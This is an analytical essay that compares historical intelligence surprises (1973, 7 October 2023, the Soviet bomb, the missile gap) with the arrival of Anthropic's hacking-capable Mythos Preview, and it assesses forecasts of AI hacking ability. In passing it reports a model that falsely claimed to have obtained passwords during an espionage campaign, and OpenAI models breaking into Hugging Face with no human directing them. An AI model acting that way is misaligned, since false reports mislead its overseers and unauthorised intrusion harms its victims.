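In October 1973 Israel had far better evidence than Kimmel did, but its intelligence service still misjudged that evidence because of an assumption that Israelis came to call the Concept. According to this assumption, Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles from the Soviet Union that could strike Israeli air bases, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. As long as Egypt lacked those weapons, analysts could regard a major attack as unlikely, whatever the Egyptian army was doing near the Suez Canal.

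The Concept began as a sound reading of good intelligence. Ashraf Marwan, an Israeli source close to the Egyptian president, had supplied documents showing that Egypt's leaders did think this way. Then, in October 1972, President Anwar Sadat told his generals that they would fight with the weapons they had. He had settled for crossing the canal and holding a strip of land within range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles. This plan did not require destroying Israel's air force first, but Israeli analysts kept watching for the aircraft.

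From then on they fitted new evidence to the old assumption. A false alarm in May 1973 seemed to confirm it. At the end of September, Egypt massed troops and announced an exercise. Israeli military intelligence accepted that explanation and attributed Syria's build-up to fear of Israel, which had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft that month. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote reports on 1 and 3 October saying that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass them on.

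The Soviet Union then began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise could hardly explain. On 5 October, Israeli military intelligence reported many signs of an offensive but still called the probability of war low. Marwan warned that night that war would begin the next day. Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October, before Israel had mobilised most of its reserves. The Agranat Commission, which investigated for the Israeli government, blamed military intelligence for persistently adhering to the Concept.

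An assumption can do this kind of damage in two ways. First, it lowers the starting estimate of the chance of war. Two independent signals, each four times as likely if war is coming, raise a 10% estimate to 64%, but raise a 1% estimate to only about 14%. An analyst who keeps collecting good signals will eventually overcome the low start. Second, and worse, the assumption gives analysts an innocent explanation for each signal. If troops near the canal are just what an analyst expects to see in an exercise, more troops do not change the estimate at all. Collecting more signals would not have helped much in September 1973 unless they tested the premise by showing whether Sadat still thought he needed the aircraft.

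### The inquiries into 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began. Israel's army published the results of its inquiry in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published a summary of its own findings in March. The army found that it had believed Hamas was deterred and preferred calm and economic benefits to a large war. It had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault on the border but had treated it as unrealistic. The Shin Bet found that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not turned them into a scenario to prepare for. It also had too few human sources in Gaza.

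On the night before the attack, dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards. Israeli officers discussed this and other signs, but thought an exercise or a defensive precaution was more likely than an invasion. Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking.

The 2023 failure closely resembles the one in 1973, including the exercise, but the assumption in 2023 was partly about capability. Israeli officers doubted that Hamas could break through a modern barrier in many places at once, so they took a detailed plan to be only an ambition. The Concept, in 1973, was about what Egypt's leaders thought they needed in order to fight. The 2023 case is therefore closer to AI, where the mistake is also likely to be about what a system can do. However, both bodies were investigating themselves, and the Shin Bet had an interest in partly blaming government policy, as it did.

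Some Israeli scholars doubt that better analysis can prevent such surprises. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, claims that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. Midway fits this claim only if the claim is limited to the opening attacks of wars. INSS's reply, *Strategic Surprise*, rejects the view that surprise is almost inevitable and focuses on improving the intelligence services' preparedness. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, separates "situational" from "fundamental" surprises. As these terms are usually used, a situational surprise is a familiar kind of event at an unexpected time or place, while a fundamental surprise reveals that the victim's whole picture was wrong. Better collection can help with situational surprises, but fundamental ones require someone to question the picture.

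### Signals and noise before April 2026

To apply this method to AI, one can list what was public before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, by the date people could have known it. In the list, DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency. It ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. HackerOne is a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies for money, and XBOW is a start-up that built an automated hacking system.

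| Public by | Signals | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Google's AI system finds a previously unknown flaw in the SQLite database | Academics report that GPT-4 can exploit 87% of 15 known flaws, but it manages only 7% without the published descriptions |
| August 2025 | DARPA's finalists find 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones; Google's Big Sleep project reports about 20 | XBOW tops HackerOne's American ranking, which depends partly on the number of reports; the lead maintainer of curl estimates that a fifth of the reports it receives are AI-written junk |
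| October 2025 | Anthropic's best score on Cybench, with ten attempts per task, reaches 76%, up from 36% in February | OpenAI reports that malicious users are mostly adding AI to old methods |
| November 2025 | Anthropic discloses an espionage campaign in which its model did 80 to 90% of the work | The model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work; MIT withdraws a paper, written with a security vendor, that attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI |
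| December 2025 | OpenAI reports a rise from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag tasks in three months, and plans as if each new model could reach its "high" level of hacking risk | OpenAI promotes its own security tool in the same announcement |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 finds more than 500 flaws in open-source software, and 22 in the Firefox browser | curl has ended cash rewards for bug reports because of the flood of worthless ones |

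Earlier false alarms also gave people some reason to discount new warnings. In 2023 security companies and the press warned about WormGPT and other criminal chatbots, many of which turned out to be scams or ordinary models with a new name. People predicted a wave of AI-driven attacks every year, and several of those predictions failed.

Sorting the evidence into two columns makes the distinction between signals and noise look clearer than it is. OpenAI's October report was accurate about the attacks the company had seen, and counts as noise only because it encouraged a mistaken view of what was coming. XBOW's ranking could have gone in the other column. As at Pearl Harbor, signals and noise often came from the same source. The disclosure of the espionage campaign, for example, supported both an alarming and a reassuring interpretation.

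### Noise, missing evidence or assumptions

Noise was a burden on the maintainers of curl, who had to read each worthless report before they could reject it. Yet in the autumn of 2025 the same project accepted dozens of fixes for problems that a researcher had found with AI tools. An analyst could have filtered out much of the noise by counting only flaws that the software's own developers had confirmed, a simple method that American officials in 1941 lacked. By that standard the evidence was clearly getting stronger. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that through most of 2025 reports of AI-discovered flaws came in single or double digits, before Opus 4.6 found over 500.

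Missing evidence explains more. All the signals in the table came from earlier models. While Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally, outsiders had almost no evidence about it until the last days of March, apart from the company's private briefings. Levite's account of Pearl Harbor fits these weeks well, except that nobody needed to break a code to get the missing evidence. A government with access to the model could have tested it, as Anthropic did, though the model was so new that this would have given weeks of extra warning rather than years.

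The assumptions are harder to assess. Sceptics commonly believed that models only repeat known techniques, and this view had good support when they formed it. The hackers in the espionage campaign relied mainly on standard, freely available tools, and OpenAI's report on malicious users was consistent with the same view. Sceptics could even explain Google's SQLite discovery this way, because Big Sleep had looked for variations on flaws that developers had already fixed. They could see each new result as a faster version of something old, much as analysts could see each new Egyptian brigade as part of an exercise.

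Like the Concept, the view had a premise that someone could have checked. If models only repeated known techniques, they should have done badly at writing complex exploits for flaws with no published solution. IAPS reports that researchers had already used older models, with careful prompting, to produce sophisticated exploits in hours. It also reports that smaller models, some from late 2024, had completed cyber ranges when their developers gave them suitable tools and software to coordinate the attack. This evidence suggests that the assumption was already doubtful before April, at least when experts put in the work. It does not show how many officials held that assumption. The Agranat Commission could question officers and read what they had written before the war, whereas public accounts of April 2026 mostly record how officials reacted after the announcement.

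The most likely explanation is that missing evidence hid the size of the jump, while assumptions slowed preparation for a trend that was already visible. Opus 4.6 alone was reason enough to expect that more flaws would be found than software developers could quickly fix, so a government could have started speeding up its patching in February without foreseeing Mythos Preview.

### Hindsight and the evidence that would have revealed a jump

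Anyone who compiles such a table after April knows which entries to look for. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups different endings and gave one group no ending. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than the uninformed group did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. IAPS also wrote after the announcement, so hindsight may have influenced its description of Opus 4.6 as "a notable jump".

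One useful check is to take the evidence available at the end of February 2026 and imagine that the next model was only as good as the trend predicted. Nearly every entry in the table would still be there. Historians would cite the 500 flaws and OpenAI's warning as signs of steady progress, and those signs would seem as clear as the signs of a jump do now. Evidence that fits both outcomes equally well could not have warned of a jump.

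By that test, most of the signals were weak evidence of a jump. The rise to 500 flaws could have come from a larger search or a better model. Opus 4.6 had already solved nearly all the tasks in Cybench, which left the next model little room to score higher. The espionage campaign was better evidence of how attackers organised their work than of how quickly models were improving.

OpenAI's December warning deserves more weight. The company could see its own unfinished models, and a rise of 49 percentage points in three months is fast. But the two scores came from different kinds of model, one of them specialised for programming, and the warning concerned OpenAI's plans for its own products. It justified expecting dangerous models during 2026 but gave no reason to expect one to arrive in April, well ahead of the trend.

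The Firefox work was the most useful entry because Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could turn flaws it had found into working exploits. In several hundred attempts it succeeded twice, and only with some of the browser's normal protections removed. This result attracted less attention than the 22 flaws, and many readers found it reassuring, although Anthropic cautioned in March that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last. Unlike Cybench, the test left plenty of room for higher scores, and anyone with a newer model could repeat it. On its own, though, a low score was compatible with slow progress, fast progress or a jump.

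Anthropic repeated the test on Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits, and Carlini and colleagues published the result on 7 April. That result would be very unlikely if progress had been steady, so it would have greatly changed even a sceptical analyst's view. The officers in Hawaii resolved their uncertainty about Midway by arranging their own test instead of waiting for a clearer message. In March 2026 an official briefed by Anthropic could have done something similar by asking how the new model performed on the Firefox test.

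## Past misjudgements of weapons and technology

The cases closest to Mythos Preview are those in which a government misjudged what another country could build or had built, rather than surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war. In several of them, analysts wrote down a date or a number, so we can measure how wrong they were.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1948, the CIA's director sent President Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, less than a year before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the memorandum when they write that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence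 estimates had anticipated, but it does not support that figure.

The forecast had become less accurate as analysts revised it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) begins with an October 1946 estimate that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, analysts doubted that the Soviets could produce one before 1953. Five days before the Soviet test, they issued a report repeating the dates in the Truman memorandum.

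These analysts had little information because of Soviet secrecy, so they reasoned from what a bomb programme would need, above all uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and Western governments had taken control of most foreign supplies. In June 1947 the analysts judged that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb in 31 months. At that speed the Soviets would have a bomb in January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". This calculation left out Soviet espionage and the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

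The analysts also had evidence that the uranium assumption was wrong. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported in early 1947 that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear programmes, to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts worked out that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because the known ore reserves could not supply them. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

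This is the older case that most resembles AI. An outsider who cannot see a rival's unfinished models has to estimate progress from inputs such as chips and spending, and can easily mistake a shortage of one input for a firm limit. One difference is that the Soviets were deliberately building a bomb, whereas Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack.

The American government had at least partly hedged against its own forecast. Although analysts expected no early Soviet test, an interim network for detecting nuclear tests was running routinely by the spring of 1949, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. Truman could therefore announce the Soviet explosion that September, when Moscow had said nothing about it.

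### Sputnik and India's nuclear tests

The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 shocked the American public, but the government had expected it. US intelligence estimated in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so before the end of the year. Ryan and Keeley (2017) conclude in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, published in the CIA's own journal, that there was no intelligence failure. The National Security Archive (2020), which publishes declassified documents, counts Sputnik among the breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the estimates gave no launch date but got the year right, which was enough for a government to prepare.

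President Eisenhower misjudged how people would react to the Soviet Union launching the first satellite. Richard Bissell, a CIA official, had urged in 1954 that the United States launch first for prestige. The administration instead chose a navy rocket still under development over an army proposal that could have been ready a year sooner. Eisenhower wanted the satellite to look like peaceful science, and he saw little harm in coming second. In April 2026 many finance officials were in roughly the same position as the American public in 1957, learning from the news about something a few people had been discussing for weeks.

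India's tests of May 1998 are a weaker parallel. Langan Riekhof and Lin class them as a surprise capability, but according to Best's report for Congress, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998), experts had known since India's first nuclear explosion in 1974 that it could test again at any time. Analysts misjudged whether it would choose to. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which took office in March, had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 13 April, four weeks before the tests, a CIA paper suggested that no change of nuclear policy was imminent, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006).

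Indian officials had hidden the preparations from satellites and told American visitors that they were still reviewing their policy. But the inquiry that followed, led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah, also blamed the analysts' mindset. The analysts had found it hard to believe that a government would do something so damaging to its own interests, and had treated the manifesto as campaign talk. AI companies' warnings, such as OpenAI's December 2025 warning about its coming models, are similarly easy to dismiss as marketing.

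### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the assumption that failed was that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. This was plausible because the United States had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022. Here too, officials seem to have treated limited access to an input as a limit on the result. The restrictions may still have had some effect, since poor ore did handicap the Soviet bomb programme and DeepSeek might have moved faster with better chips.

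Researchers had less reason to be shocked. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November, and in December it had published a detailed paper on V3, the model it built R1 from. The evidence was public and easy to read, which makes this the clearest case of a warning failure where specialists had the information and officials did not.

### Bombers, missiles and Iraq

In 1955 the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past a Moscow reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, which implied a fleet of up to 40 after the usual allowance for aircraft under repair. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reprints the estimate that followed in March 1956, which predicted 400 Bisons and 300 Bears (another heavy bomber) by mid-1959. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

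The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would want a large bomber force. They mentioned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, as it did, but they did not adjust their numbers for it. That summer, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the pictures disproved the US Air Force's claim that almost 100 Bisons already existed. Forecasts came down more slowly. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son and aide, compares two forecasts for 1960. The 1957 estimate predicted 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers, and the 1958 estimate only 100 to 200.

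The scare led the Senate in 1956 to vote the Air Force nearly $1 billion more than the administration had requested. However, the photographs helped the White House turn down requests for extra bombers.

By then the worry had shifted to missiles. In December 1957, soon after Sputnik, analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in service between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. Every member of the board that approved the estimate thought more than 200 unlikely, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. In September 1961 analysts cut their estimate of the current number to between 10 and 25, which was still somewhat high. According to later Western counts, the Soviets did not pass 140 until about 1964.

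A 1968 review in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970) explains the error. The Americans could monitor test flights, so they knew that the missile worked. They had almost no evidence about how many the Soviets were producing and deploying, but decided that this did not mean the missiles weren't there. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, drafted a note in 1961 admitting that analysts would rather have given no numbers, but felt that the threat was too important to leave them out. The agency had consulted 40 outside advisers and invited dissent. Jeremiah's review later recommended using outside experts to counter fixed ideas, but these advisers had no better evidence on deployment than the analysts did.

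According to the review, the estimates contributed to the "missile gap" crisis without causing it. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and, as president, sped up American missile programmes in early 1961, before analysts had corrected the numbers. He had other reasons to speed them up, so the effect of the error is hard to isolate.

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq was the most damaging. In it, analysts judged that Saddam Hussein had continued programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion of 2003, American forces found no such programmes, and the official search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden stock of chemical weapons in 1991. Analysts knew that Saddam had used chemical weapons and had deceived and obstructed inspectors, so they took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. They had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the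 1991 Gulf War, as inspectors discovered afterwards. About 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war that began in 2003. The estimate was only one of its causes, since the Bush administration had been planning for war before analysts wrote it.

Both the missile and Iraqi estimates were hard to lower because analysts could explain away the lack of evidence. Someone who believes that criminals are secretly using powerful AI models could make the same mistake. The missile case also shows the risk of inferring widespread use from a successful demonstration, although software can move from one to the other more quickly. A missile force needs factories and launch sites, while a model can be copied immediately, even if running it at scale takes many chips.

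| Case | Error in years | Main cause | Similarity to AI hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Nearly 4 too late by the most probable date, under 1 by the earliest | Analysts trusted ore surveys over evidence of uranium production | High: outsiders infer progress from inputs |
| Sputnik, 1957 | None | The president expected little public reaction | Medium: insiders knew, the public did not |
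| India, 1998 | No dated forecast; the tests came 4 weeks after "not imminent" | Analysts discounted a public promise | Low: the capability was known |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | No dated official forecast | Officials underrated Chinese developers | High: specialists could read the evidence |
| Bomber gap, 1956 | The fleet never reached the forecast size | Analysts assumed that Moscow wanted many bombers | Low: the question was how many aircraft a state would build |
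| Missile gap, 1960 | About 3 too early | Analysts inferred mass deployment from successful tests | Medium: a demonstration does not reveal the scale of use |
| Iraq, 2002 | About 11 out of date on chemical weapons | Analysts took missing evidence for concealment | Low: a hostile state controlled access |

By this measure the surprise over Mythos Preview was small, about seven months on Epoch AI's index. But the size of an error in years is a poor guide to how much preparation time people lose. The CIA expected that even if the Soviets had their first bomb in 1950, they would have no more than 50 by 1955. By contrast, a capable AI model can be used against many targets as soon as the first copy exists.

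### Situational and fundamental surprise

Bar's distinction between situational and fundamental surprises goes back to the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir, who wrote about it in 1983. In a situational surprise the victim is wrong about when or where something will happen, and in a fundamental one about what is possible. Lanir illustrated this with a story about the lexicographer Noah Webster, who came home early and found his wife in the arms of a servant. She told him he had surprised her, and he replied that she had astonished him. Her surprise was situational, because she had only misjudged when he would return.

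The categories are less distinct in practice. Shapira notes in *Early Warning Revisited* that Lanir considered the 1973 war a fundamental surprise for Israel. Bar calls it situational because Israeli intelligence was watching the Egyptian and Syrian armies. Bar classifies a surprise by whether the threat was already known, and Lanir by whether the victim's basic beliefs survived it.

Bar also suggests telling situational surprises from fundamental ones by how long recovery takes. An intelligence service already has most of the people and sources it needs after a situational surprise, but has to recruit and develop them after a fundamental one. For example, Western agencies had few linguists or regional experts ready for Afghanistan in 2001.

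For specialists in AI and security, April 2026 was mostly a situational surprise. They had been measuring the trend for more than a year and expected models to write serious exploits eventually, but they were wrong about when. They also recovered quickly. The AI Security Institute already had cyber ranges to test the new model on. The exceptions were specialists who had believed that models could only repeat known techniques, and so had been wrong about what was possible.

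For many officials, particularly in finance, it was closer to a fundamental surprise. It cast doubt on their basic assumption that defenders have time, and they had few people to ask about it. The evidence for this is thinner, since little is public about what they believed beforehand. Their position also varied by country. Britain's government had its own testers, though its ministers were as startled as anyone.

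The July break-in at Hugging Face, which no human directed, shows the same division. AI safety researchers had written for years about systems that pursue a goal by means nobody intended, while security planners mostly assume that a person or government is behind an attack.

### Warnings that worked and years without a surprise

People remember these cases because something went wrong, which limits what can be learned from them. Suppose analysts relied on fixed assumptions in 200 estimates, and 180 proved correct. A scholar who studied only the 20 failures would find a fixed assumption behind every one, but would miss that such estimates were right nine times out of ten. Four underestimates and three overestimates also do not show which error is more common.

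This literature pays little attention to periods when nothing happened. The CIA office that misjudged the Soviet bomb also insisted throughout the late 1940s that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury reports that later research found this judgement was correct and restrained Western responses. It is far less famous than the mistake about the bomb because no attack came.

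Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. In late 1995 American intelligence detected preparations at India's nuclear test site, Washington protested, and India did not test. Many observers credit the warning with preventing a test. But documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that officials were unsure whether India's prime minister had approved one, and State Department intelligence eventually predicted that there would be none, so the warning may not have prevented anything. Gat's claim that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century succeeded has a similar weakness, because it may leave out states that called off an attack after being detected.

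For AI hacking, a fair sample would include every leading model since the AI Security Institute began testing in 2023. Most of these must have been closer to the trend than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. A sign that appeared before Mythos Preview is useful as a warning only if it was missing or weaker before the models that were closer to the trend.

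## How well people have forecast AI hacking ability

People who forecast AI progress often give a number and a date, as the analysts of the Soviet bomb did, and many of those dates have now passed. The largest set of checkable forecasts about hacking comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, it asked 421 people what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. One question was about the best score on Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

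### The 2025 survey

The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score so far was 35%. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. Respondents did better on the other four tests. Some starting scores changed while the survey was open because OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
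| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is a human expert's reference score) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

These forecasters took AI's potential seriously. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

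Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and suggested two explanations for the error on Cybench. Some respondents expected the test to be hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, but Anthropic and OpenAI both published them. This second group may have judged AI's ability correctly and been wrong only about what companies would disclose.

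The organisers themselves found a third explanation, which is that the question's starting score was out of date. In a May 2025 update, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote that the American government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The organisers had not known this when they wrote the question. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%. On that assumption, the out-of-date score accounts for half of the error, and the other half is slightly smaller than the error on OSWorld.

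A few people did foresee a higher score. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published it and helped to run the survey, did particularly well on the Cybench question. But the comparison includes only staff who agreed to be named, and their results on other questions were mixed.

### A fitted curve, a scenario and an official assessment

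If forecasters erred mainly by neglecting the trend, a forecast made purely by extrapolation should have done much better. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made one in February 2025, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted a straight line to leading models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to scores on a particular test. For January 2026, they forecast a Cybench score of 55% with simple surrounding software, or 66% with the best publicly known set-ups.

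The higher figure is only four points above the survey's median. On SWE-bench Verified the two forecasts were also close, at 87% (the projection Meserole later cited to Congress) and 88%, and both were too high. The survey and the trend projection had almost the same errors, so neglect of the trend can explain only a little of the error on Cybench.

One problem with the curve was that Cybench was about six months old and few people had worked on getting high scores on it. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains that models get from reasoning for longer before they answer. They expected a score of 90% around December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks in February 2026, before the interval began.

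A more aggressive forecast was closer. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast within three years. In a supplement, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted that the best model inside the leading company would score 80% on Cybench in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026, with up to ten attempts at each task. A public model reached 82% by December 2025. Peters notes that Anthropic reported that score for Claude Opus 4.5 with one attempt per task, although on a subset of the 40 tasks. Mythos Preview completed every task in the version Anthropic ran, about eight months before Dean's predicted date for a 100% score.

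Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon", the length of task that a model could complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a top team of five people would take. Dean expected it to rise from 10 minutes in December 2024 to 50 minutes a year later and five hours by December 2026. Five hours for five people is 25 hours of work. The nearest available check is The Last Ones, which would take one person about 20 hours. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts. The forecast therefore seems to have been some months too slow, though one undefended network is a poor sample of all hacking tasks.

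That is surprising, because *AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July they had raised this to about 75%. Hacking was an exception, and even they did not foresee this in February. Eight weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they judged that models were very strong as assistants to human hackers but thought it unclear how good the models were alone.

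Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, published a forecast in May 2025 called *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which used words tied to ranges of probability. NCSC judged it "highly likely" (80 to 90%) that AI would make attackers with the skill to adapt models or build their own better at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. It called advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely" before 2027, and thought skilled people would have to stay involved.

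The first judgement predicted the right direction but was too narrow about how the change would happen. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose commercial model, and OpenAI soon sold one with similar hacking skills.

The NCSC's judgement about automation looks poor in hindsight. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without human direction. On a strict reading this might not count, because the NCSC was writing about deliberate attackers and no attacker had directed the models at Hugging Face. One event also doesn't refute "unlikely", which means a 25 to 35% chance on the official scale. But anyone who took the assessment to mean that models would lack the ability until 2027 would have been wrong.

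The NCSC also wrote that "Technical surprise is likely." On the same scale, "likely" means 55 to 75%. The warning was sensible, but nobody can score it because the NCSC did not define a surprise.

### Whether the errors go beyond hacking

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in many areas, including hacking. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but interpreting their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

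Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. One reason is that Todd was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

This is good evidence of a general tendency, though weaker than the number of missed forecasts suggests. Nearly all of those forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so the misses are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people might have been too optimistic about everything at once. Even in these months, the survey's forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

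Later panels kept making the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a competitive programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

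The round that began on 20 April 2026 is more relevant, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 13 days earlier. The panel predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks, at 80% success, by the end of the year. The organisers gave a starting figure of 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). As with Cybench, the organisers had used the best figure they had, but a better model already existed.

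### Forecasts of damage

A forecast of AI hacking ability can be wrong even when a forecast of harm is right, because harm also requires an attacker with access to the model, a reason to use it and a victim who has not patched in time. Somebody must then notice the damage and trace it to AI.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries and was open from 19 December 2025 to 1 July 2026. The conditions were fairly easy to meet. AI-written phishing messages would have counted as substantial use of AI, and a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million as significant disruption. A recognised body also had to attribute the attack to a state or a state-linked group. The last combined forecast of the 67 participants was 4%, and no such attack occurred.

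The 4% estimate is weak evidence of forecasting skill because it came at the end, when almost no time remained for an attack. It shows little about what the group expected in December. One question with the answer "no" is also too little evidence to judge whether a forecaster who would say 4% is better than one who would say 20%. And an attack would not have counted if nobody had detected the use of AI.

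The panel's forecasts of cybercrime are harder to dismiss as alarmist. Americans reported losses of $10.3 billion to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, experts predicted losses under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. The last column below shows what losses would be if they kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate of about 27% a year.

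| Year | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress | Recent growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

By 2031 even the experts' rapid-progress forecast is below the simple extrapolation, although they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more if AI progress is rapid. They may be right to expect slower growth, since few quantities grow by 27% a year for long, but they do not seem to have panicked about Mythos Preview. Many of them expected the rise to come mainly from deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, so the FBI's total will be a poor measure of hacking.

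The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the likely causes. They thought such a disaster, if it happens, was as likely to come after 2035 as before.

Some public predictions of harm have been too bold. In 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, forecast that an AI-driven attack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN within a year. The UN Security Council did discuss AI risks in September 2026, but no attack had clearly prompted the discussion. The report generously graded its prediction "partial". Security vendors' yearly predictions of a wave of AI attacks have also been too bold.

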